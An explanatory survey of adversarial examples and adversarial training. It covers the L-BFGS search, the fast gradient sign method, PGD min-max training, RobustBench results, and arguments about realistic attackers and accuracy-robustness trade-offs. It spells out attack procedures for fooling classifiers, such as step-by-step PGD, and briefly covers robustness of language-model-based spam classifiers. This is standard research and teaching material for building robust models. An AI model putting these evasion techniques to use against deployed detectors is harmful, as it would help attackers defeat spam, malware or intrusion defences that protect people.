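In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and six co-authors, including Goodfellow, put *Intriguing properties of neural networks* online. It introduced the term "adversarial examples". They wanted the smallest change to an image x that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label l. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that this is very difficult to solve directly, so they minimised

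c × ‖x − x′‖² + loss(f(x′), l)

The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes, multiplied by a constant c. The second is small when the network gives x′ the label l. A larger c keeps the image closer to the original but makes the wrong label harder to reach. Szegedy's group used a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS to search for the value of c that produced the smallest successful change.

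*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) lists the main findings. The search reliably found adversarial examples. On ImageNet, people could not distinguish some of the altered photographs from the originals. Networks with a different architecture, or trained on a different part of the data, often misclassified the same altered image. Simple linear classifiers were also vulnerable.

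According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Szegedy's group observed that randomly sampling images around a correctly classified one was an inefficient way to find adversarial examples because they are so sparse.

The transfer between networks helps an attacker who has no access to the model he wants to fool. He can train his own network, find an altered image that fools it, and send that image to the target model. The attacker in the PDF experiment did something similar, but he knew what type of classifier the target was and copied it.

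### When the field began

In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review, Biggio and Roli date the study of such attacks from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published their spam game. Many later papers date it from 2014, when Szegedy's paper was formally published, but Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about the field. They count the disguised spam messages in Dalvi's work and in Lowd and Meek's as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They also cite the Berkeley taxonomy of 2006 and the workshops that started in 2007. Before 2004, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues had already shown that fake fingers made of plastic-like materials could fool fingerprint readers.

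Real attackers had also been altering images for years. Biggio and Roli describe how, in 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images. Mail providers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers covered the images with random noise to make the text harder for the software to read.

Biggio and Roli complain that neural network researchers rediscovered earlier findings. They are clearly right about who came first, since Dalvi and colleagues had already worked out both an attack and a defence.

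But the neural-network results did cast doubt on many researchers' belief that image networks had learned what objects look like, because an invisible change to an image could make a network classify one object as another. Attacks on spam filters had not raised this doubt. Anyone reading a spam message can see the extra words, and nobody believed that a filter which adds up word weights understood mail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compare the vulnerable classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works well on natural data but proves to be a fake elsewhere. This concerned people who had no interest in security, because it suggested that high test scores were weaker evidence of what a network had learned than they had thought.

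It also brought in far more researchers. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their review, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, put the total at over 2,000 around 2020. Gilmer and colleagues agree with Biggio and Roli that most of this work developed without close connections to the earlier research.

### How small changes add up

Szegedy's paper left open why the failures occur. Some researchers suspected that deep networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too close to linear.

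Consider a linear classifier that multiplies each value in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. The attacker raises each value by 0.007 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.007 if its weight is negative. Every change now pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

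0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

If the score is a log-odds, this is enough to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer from 99.3% (a score of 5) to 0.4% (a score of −5.5). The same change to a 784-pixel image with weights of the same size would shift the score by only 0.05. The limit on each value stays the same as images get larger, but the total effect grows with the number of values.

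Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.01 and the attacker picks each sign at random, the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The deliberate change produces a shift 388 times as large. This would explain why networks handle random noise well but not deliberate attacks.

On the input scale of GoogLeNet, the network in the paper's best-known demonstration, a change of 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences below the precision of its input. The model is therefore wrong to change its answer in response to such an alteration, whether or not the alteration is realistic.

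Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. If the loss is roughly linear near an image, one gradient is enough to find a damaging alteration:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The fast gradient sign method moves each input value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. On MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.25, it raised one neural network's error to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read digits with changes of this size, since each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error was wrong on 99% of the altered digits.

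The success of such a crude attack is good but not conclusive evidence for the linear account. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an ordinary image and its altered version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account.

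That conclusion seems too strong. The slope could change a little at each of many boundaries and still point in roughly the same direction, and the method would not work as well as it does if the first slope were uninformative. But the result does show that the account, though exact for linear classifiers, is an approximation for neural networks that gets worse as the alterations grow.

### Putting the attack into training

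Szegedy's group had already tried to train networks on adversarial examples, but L-BFGS was so slow that, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes, doing this for every image in a large data set was almost impossible. The fast gradient sign method needs only one extra gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on a new objective that weighted the losses on the original and altered images equally. They recalculated the alterations throughout training so that each one targeted the current version of the network.

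The network's error under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks, trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4% under attack. Random noise barely helped, which fits the calculation above.

Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits, lowering a larger network's error from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. On harder tasks, however, it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

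However, the 17.9% error was measured under one kind of attack, and a network can learn to resist that kind but remain vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained against large one-step alterations overfitted to them, because the method produces a narrow range of examples. These networks still failed against an attacker who took several smaller steps.

### The min-max objective

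In 2017 Mądry and colleagues started instead from the guarantee they wanted. They looked for the network parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expectation is again the robust risk, where L is the loss and S is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may add to an image x. The attacker solves the inner problem of finding the worst δ for a given network and image. The designer solves the outer problem of finding the network that does best when the attacker always finds the worst δ.

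Mądry and colleagues trace the idea to Wald, and Globerson and Roweis had already used a version of it for spam filters. The Mądry paper showed that it could work for large neural networks and that it described most existing attacks and defences. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, approximates a solution to the inner problem in one step.

For CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by up to ε = 8. Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst alteration by projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimising, although here the steps go uphill to increase the loss:

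1. Start from a random image in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, seven times in all during training.

Suppose a colour value is 100 and the attacker may change it by up to 8, to anything from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103, where the gradient is positive, so raising the value increases the loss. Steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which is outside the limit, so the attack resets it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because all the other values are changing too.

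The outer update is then ordinary training. The designer takes a small batch of images, replaces each one with the altered version PGD found, computes the gradient of the loss on those versions with respect to θ, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. The network has now changed, so the designer has to run the attack again for the next batch. Each step computes seven gradients for the attack and one for the update, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

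Changing θ can also change which alteration is worst. But by Danskin's theorem, for suitably smooth functions, the gradient at the current worst alteration still gives a direction that reduces the robust risk.

If the search misses the worst alteration, training can make the network easier to attack. Suppose the network has a single parameter θ and the attacker has two alterations, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 2)². At θ = 0 these are 1 and 4, so the second is worse. Its loss falls as θ decreases, so the designer lowers θ, and at θ = −0.1 the larger loss is 3.61. If the search had found only the first alteration, the designer would have raised θ, and at θ = 0.1 the larger loss would have been 4.41.

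### Why the maximum is only approximate

Nobody can check every allowed alteration. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can usually take 17 values within the limit, which gives about 10^3,780 possible images. Gradient steps avoid this search, but they can end at a point where every small change lowers the loss, even though another allowed image has a much higher loss.

Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at many different images, but the losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that attacks that rely only on gradients will not do much better than PGD, and that a network that resists PGD will therefore resist other such attacks.

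They admitted that isolated images with a much higher loss might still exist. Their networks also don't meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem, because they are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training. These results give good reason to think that the method works, but they don't prove that the measured error is the true robust risk. The errors PGD finds are real, but a better attack might find more, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly however the attacker alters them within the rules.

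### Results on CIFAR-10

The paper's large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy depended on the attack:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, 7 steps | 64.2% |
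| PGD on an ordinarily trained copy, 7 steps | 86.0% |

The last two rows show an attacker who cannot see the network and has to design his images against another one. If that other network is an ordinary one, the images have almost no effect on the network he is targeting.

An accuracy of 45.8% is far better than ordinary training achieves. When RobustBench tested an ordinarily trained network with the same limit on changes, the network's accuracy fell from 94.78% to 0.00%. Mądry and colleagues still called their result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to do better. Network size mattered a great deal in their experiments. Some small networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although ordinary training had worked on them.

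They did much better on MNIST, where a network with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits was still 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack. The paper ends with the hope that robust networks "may be within current reach".

Later tests of the CIFAR-10 network used AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that needs no tuning. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, made it the standard because it had given reliable results on many models. A version of Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04% on this test, close to their own figure, so their PGD attack had been nearly as strong as the best later attacks.

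As of April 2026, the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024 and has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, again with ε at 8. Its designers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, is second. It scored higher on AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack better suited to it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse as the most robust. He counts 98 models in this part of the leaderboard, none published after 2024.

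In about seven years, the best accuracy under attack rose from roughly 44% to 74%, but an attacker can still fool the best network on more than one photograph in four.

Perfect accuracy may not be possible under these rules. The top-ranked network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which also describes a small test in which people looked at the 2,629 altered images the network had got wrong. If we assume they would have got all the others right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%. Everyone did clearly worse on the altered images than on the originals, so some of the alterations had made the photographs hard to recognise, and a network that failed on those would be making the same mistakes as a person.

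### The objection to the allowed set

Gilmer and colleagues don't dispute that networks have become better at resisting small pixel changes, but they question whether any attacker would limit himself to such changes. They think papers on this kind of defence mostly study "toy games" unconnected to any specific security problem.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what they are free to do. The most constrained attacker is given an image and can make only undetectable changes to it. A second kind may make visible changes as long as the content survives. A third may send any input that doesn't look suspicious, and a fourth may send any input that carries out some function, as malware must. The least constrained attacker may send anything.

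In their example of visible changes, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers notice but don't mind, because they want the stream to stay up. Limiting the change in each colour value to 8 excludes these tricks, because a crop that moves a sharp edge between black and white by a single pixel changes the values along that edge by 255.

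A designer cannot solve this by raising the limit until the allowed set includes such attacks. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every value by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey, and then no classifier can succeed. Yet a crop changes many values by more than that and leaves the boxers recognisable. Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether the content has survived, so the allowed set leaves out harmless-looking images that a real attacker would use. The test of people suggests that at ε = 8 the set already includes a few images that nobody could fairly expect a classifier to get right.

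Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier research from their criticism, including work on spam, malware and intrusion detection where the limits on the attacker had a realistic justification. The PDF experiment is a good example, since it let the attacker add keywords but not remove them. Their criticism also doesn't apply to people who study small changes for other reasons, such as understanding what networks learn.

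### Do attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and four colleagues raised a different objection in 2022, in a paper whose title begins *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to prepare a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection. Intruders can't normally see the detector's parameters, and operators don't set up detectors to answer outsiders' queries, so intruders will probably make simple changes without knowing anything about the model. The paper gives these as reasons to doubt that expensive defences against gradient attacks are worthwhile in intrusion detection.

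*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

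The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. A successful evasion may go unnoticed, and even a defender who finds the altered file may not be able to tell how the attacker produced it. Still, attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, and for many systems that method will not involve computing gradients.

Even if Apruzzese and colleagues are right about what attackers do, that is a weaker objection to the min-max objective than it seems. The designer uses gradients to find the worst input in the allowed set. Once the network classifies that input correctly, it doesn't matter how an attacker would have looked for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the related reply that an attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one, and repeat from there. This takes more attempts but can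 produce the same inputs. On a linear classifier, the attacker could also work out the weights from queries, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did.

The objection is stronger as advice on where to spend money. A company that trains its malware detector against gradient attacks while intruders get in with stolen passwords is spending on the wrong defense.

### A minimum test

The main argument for testing a classifier against small pixel changes is that it ought to pass this test before anyone trusts it with a harder one. Robust risk cannot be lower for a larger set of allowed changes that contains the small one. If an attacker can fool a network on 26% of images with pixel changes of up to 8, he can fool it on at least 26% when he may also crop or repaint them. Mądry and colleagues describe robustness to well-defined attacks as a "stepping stone" to fully resistant models, and say that better measures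 of visual similarity are an important direction for research.

This argument works only if the attacker can make every small change. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't control each pixel that a passing car's camera records, so his allowed set doesn't contain all the small pixel changes, and a network that fails the pixel test might still withstand his stickers. Passing the test proves even less. The best network on the leaderboard may be no better than an ordinary one at recognising a cropped broadcast, because its training never included crops.

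Pixel limits are also easy to work with. A designer can check whether an image is in the set, can bring it back inside by moving any value that exceeds its limit back to that limit, and can usually assume that the correct label hasn't changed. Researchers can then compare methods on the same problem, as they did with average error. The small set is therefore useful for testing whether training against a worst case works at all, and the rise from 44% to 74% suggests that it does, at least in part.

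The min-max formula doesn't require pixel limits. The company that wants to recognise pirated broadcasts could define its allowed set as every crop that keeps at least three-quarters of the picture, and train on whichever crop gives the highest loss. It could search that set by trying a few thousand crops, but nobody knows how to search the far larger set of messages a spammer could send.

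## What worst-case accuracy costs

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered photographs by about eight percentage points. Researchers have argued both that a better training method could avoid this loss and that the loss comes with the robust objective itself. They have also found that a robust classifier can take more data and computation to train. Most of the proofs concern artificial data, so their conclusions need to be checked against real networks.

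### Many weak features and one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In a version with 10,000 weak features, each one follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label's only about 51% of the time.

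The average of all 10,000 is far more informative. Its mean is still 0.03 times the label, but averaging divides the standard deviation by √10,000, to 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if noise moves it by more than three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. He shifts each weak feature by the full amount against the label, so its mean goes from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the same classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time.

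The input also has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. A shift of 0.06 can at most reduce a 1 to 0.94, so the sign stays the same.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak average | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

A designer who minimises average error prefers the weak average, while one who minimises robust risk prefers the strong feature.

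Combining the features doesn't avoid the choice, because the classifier must still decide which to follow when the strong feature and the weak average disagree. They disagree on about 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak average is nearly always right, and on about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, because the attacker's shift makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. To be right on 99% of ordinary inputs, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements, which limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%. If ordinary accuracy drops to 96%, that limit rises to 76%.

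More data would not help, since the argument already assumes that the designer knows the distribution exactly. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern across 18 ImageNet classifiers. On its fitted curve, the pixel change needed to fool a network roughly halves as ordinary accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. This is only a correlation, and the networks also differed in design.

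A designer can keep more ordinary accuracy by requiring less robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "probabilistically robust learning", which requires a classifier to withstand most allowed alterations rather than all. In some high-dimensional settings, this objective does not reduce ordinary accuracy and needs no more data than ordinary learning. In the example above, random shifts of 0.06 mostly cancel out, so the weak average resists practically every allowed alteration, but an attacker will look for the few that still work.

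### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image networks rely on patterns much like the weak features in the task above. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed alteration. Under attack, a weak feature's correlation with the label falls from 0.03 to −0.03, while the strong feature's falls only from 0.90 to 0.84. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

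To test whether real images contain useful features that are not robust, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a class at random and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class. The change is about 2 levels out of 255 in a typical colour value.
3. Give the altered image the label of that class, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "cat".
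4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It classified 87.9% correctly on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Ordinary training reached 95.3% and 96.6% respectively. Training on the alterations taught the new network to recognise ordinary photographs, which should not have happened if they had exploited only meaningless quirks of the original network.

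In a harder version, the new label was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like from these data would classify ordinary dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They started from a random training image, changed it until an adversarially trained network's internal response to it matched the network's response to another image, and gave it that other image's label. They repeated this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the results in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set using an ordinary network instead. Each attack limit in the table is the square root of the sum of squared changes to an image's colour values, which run from 0 to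 1.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images matched to robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images matched to ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore made ordinarily trained models fairly robust, though much less robust than adversarially trained ones. This is good evidence that the vulnerability comes partly from which features in the data are useful for prediction.

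Several researchers published criticisms later in 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the random relabelling had let faint robust cues through, and calculated that such cues could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This leak can't account for the version that relabelled every dog as a frog, because the robust cues there pointed to the wrong class.

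Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a working classifier on a completely mislabelled set of unaltered images. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. If he is right, good test accuracy after such training is weaker evidence about the alterations, because wrong labels can also carry information the original network learned.

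Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one particular network. They don't transfer to other networks, and training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and said their own results did not rule them out. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates attacks on fragile but useful features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. Making a network robust can lower its accuracy if it has to give up useful features, but need not if only bugs have to be fixed.

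### Are the two goals compatible for real images?

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap because any combination of feature values can occur with either label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes also overlap in image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest pair of training images from different classes.

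| Images | Usual limit on the attacker | Closest pair from different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

After they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the distance was more than twice the attacker's limit in every collection.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust whenever the classes are at least twice the attacker's limit apart. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. In CIFAR-10, different classes are at least 54 levels apart on the 255-level pixel scale, and the attacker may change each value by 8. A cat photograph starts at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 54 from every other class. After the attack, it is at most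 8 from the cat class and at least 46 from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

This classifier has to know every possible member of each class, but a designer has only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be closer in pixel distance to a dog in the training set than to any of the cats. So the theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not how to learn it. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two robust methods and improved their test accuracy.

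Yang and colleagues make a strong case that the usual image collections do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the usual perturbation limits. They do not refute the theorem about overlapping classes, and classes that are separated in a collection may not be separated across all the images that could occur. Even when classes are separated, accuracy and robustness remain different objectives. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is not robust.

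*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies classifiers whose decision boundary can take any shape. It compares the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible average error. The distance between their boundaries is at most proportional to ε, the attacker's limit, or to √ε if the Bayes classifier is less regular. Reducing ε to a quarter therefore reduces the bound to a quarter in the first case and to a half in the second. The result does not bound how many more mistakes the robust classifier makes.

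*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified versions of the networks behind language models, which infer a rule from examples in their input. It proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training lowers their ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

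*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which one example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy but not for robust accuracy. Suppose each example has 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of either 1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, with added normal noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The learner has to work out the sign of each feature's mean in each class.

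A simple learner takes one example from the first class and uses its feature values as weights. Each weight has the right sign only about 58% of the time, but across 10,000 features this small advantage adds up, and the learner classifies about 99.99% of new inputs correctly. But if an attacker can shift each feature by 0.5, accuracy falls almost to zero. Noise in that one example makes the weights about four times as large as the true means, so every shift has a large effect on the weighted sum.

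Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights. With ten examples, this classifier is right more than 99% of the time under the same attack. With 100 million features and noise of 50, one example is again just enough for ordinary accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes over 500. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth. For a fixed attack, the number of examples needed rises roughly with the square root of the number of features.

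How many extra training examples robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly 1 or −1 and the attacker may shift it by less than 1, a classifier can round each feature back to its original value. In a model like this, Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning if the classifier rounds its inputs, though linear classifiers without rounding still need far more. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why researchers made progress on them much sooner than on photographs.

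On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the training set seemed large enough for ordinary learning but too small for robust learning.

People do not have to label all the extra examples. In the task with 10,000 features, a classifier trained on one labelled example is accurate enough to label the other nine. In 2019 groups led by Yair Carmon and Jean-Baptiste Alayrac used unlabelled images in much this way for adversarial training. Later researchers, including the designers of the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard, added artificial images. That network does far better under attack than the one Schmidt and colleagues trained, but it also differs in size and design, so the extra data can't account for all of the improvement.

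### Why the learner may have to leave its class

In ordinary PAC learning, a learner can handle any class with finite VC dimension by choosing the rule in that class with the fewest training mistakes. This method is proper, meaning that it always returns a rule from the class. An improper learner may return a rule outside the class. If the class is conjunctions, for example, it may return a majority vote of three conjunctions, which may not be a conjunction itself.

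Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that proper learning can fail completely when the aim is low robust risk. A small example illustrates their construction. Suppose there are 300 messages, all legitimate, but only 200 ever occur, and the learner doesn't know which. Every rule in the class accepts all 300 but wrongly blocks altered versions of 100 of them. There is one rule for each possible choice of 100 messages, and no two rules wrongly block the same altered version. The rule that blocks only altered versions of the 100 messages that never occur has a robust risk of zero.

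Suppose the learner has been trained on 100 different messages. It can choose a rule with no flaws near those, but it has no data on the other 200, half of which occur. On average, 50 of the rule's flaws will lie near messages that occur, so its robust risk is 25%.

A majority vote of any three rules has no flaws, because an attacker would need an altered message that at least two of them misjudge, and no two rules share a flaw. The vote is improper, meaning that no single rule in the class behaves like it.

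With more training data, a proper learner could solve this small example. But for any amount of training data, there is a larger version that no proper learner can solve with that amount. Montasser and colleagues combined versions of every size into one class, with a VC dimension of only 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly. They also proved that for every class of finite VC dimension, some improper learner succeeds, whatever alterations the attacker may make.

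An earlier bound on the number of examples needed for robust learning grew exponentially with the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced this to linear growth, as in ordinary learning. The method draws many random samples from the training set, finds the rule with the lowest robust error on each sample, and takes a majority vote of these rules.

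The number of rules still has to grow with a quantity called the dual VC dimension, which is modest for linear classifiers but can be as large as 2,047 for a class of VC dimension 10. With fewer rules, the learner can fail no matter how much data it has, whereas three can be enough for ordinary learning. The method also assumes that the learner can find the rule with the lowest robust error on a sample. Adversarial training only approximates this for neural networks.

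The linear growth of the VC bounds is consistent with the gap between one example and ten in Schmidt and colleagues' task. The bounds must hold for the hardest distribution, so for a linear classifier they grow in proportion to the number of features, here 10,000, for both objectives. The gap appears on an unusually easy distribution, where ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than the bounds indicate.

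### What an efficient algorithm can find

Finding a robust classifier may take impractically long even when the training set contains enough information to identify one. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) considered four possible reasons why known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

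There is an argument against a shortage of data being the main reason robust classifiers are hard to learn. If the robust classifier is one of a finite set of candidates, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of that set, much as in the bound for ordinary learning. But the learning method behind this result may have to try every candidate.

They then constructed a task that an ordinary linear classifier can learn quickly, and where a modest number of examples is also enough to determine a robust classifier. As Ilyas and colleagues explain, the inputs contain a faint signal that reveals the label. An ordinary learner can use that signal, but an attacker can overwrite it with a small change. A robust learner has to find a second pattern in a few directions hidden among many directions of random noise.

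The proof that this pattern is hard to find uses the statistical query model. A learner in this model has no access to individual examples. It can only query averages over the data, such as the share of spam that contains two particular words, and each answer has a small error. Many standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description. The hidden pattern has almost the same averages as pure noise, so any such learner needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

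*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, a follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), bases a similar result on a standard cryptographic assumption instead of the query model. For the new task in that paper, a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

These results prove that computation can be the obstacle, though not necessarily for photographs. Bubeck and colleagues designed the tasks to be hard, and natural images may contain robust patterns that are much easier to find.

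### What scale has bought so far

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the attacker's success rate by 3.2%, so going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower it by only about 14%. A model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller but carefully selected sets did better than models trained on much more data, so adding data alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness.

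A model can also use more computation when it answers, such as by reasoning longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this may improve results on ordinary inputs without improving them on attacked ones. In its experiments on models that handle both images and text, extra computation helped much more when training had already given the model some resistance to attacks.

As models get larger, the computation needed for adversarial training appears to grow more slowly than the computation for their original training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam classifiers of different sizes from Pythia, a family of open language models. It measured how much computation adversarial training needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10%, including the computation for finding the attacks. This amount grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78).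 By the central estimate, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. Adversarial training took about 0.3% as much computation as the original training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

The target still allows an attack to succeed on almost one message in ten, so those percentages make robustness look easier to achieve than it is. The result also depends on the attack used in training. No classifier of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack based on random tokens (words or parts of words).

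## Measuring error against an attacker who adapts

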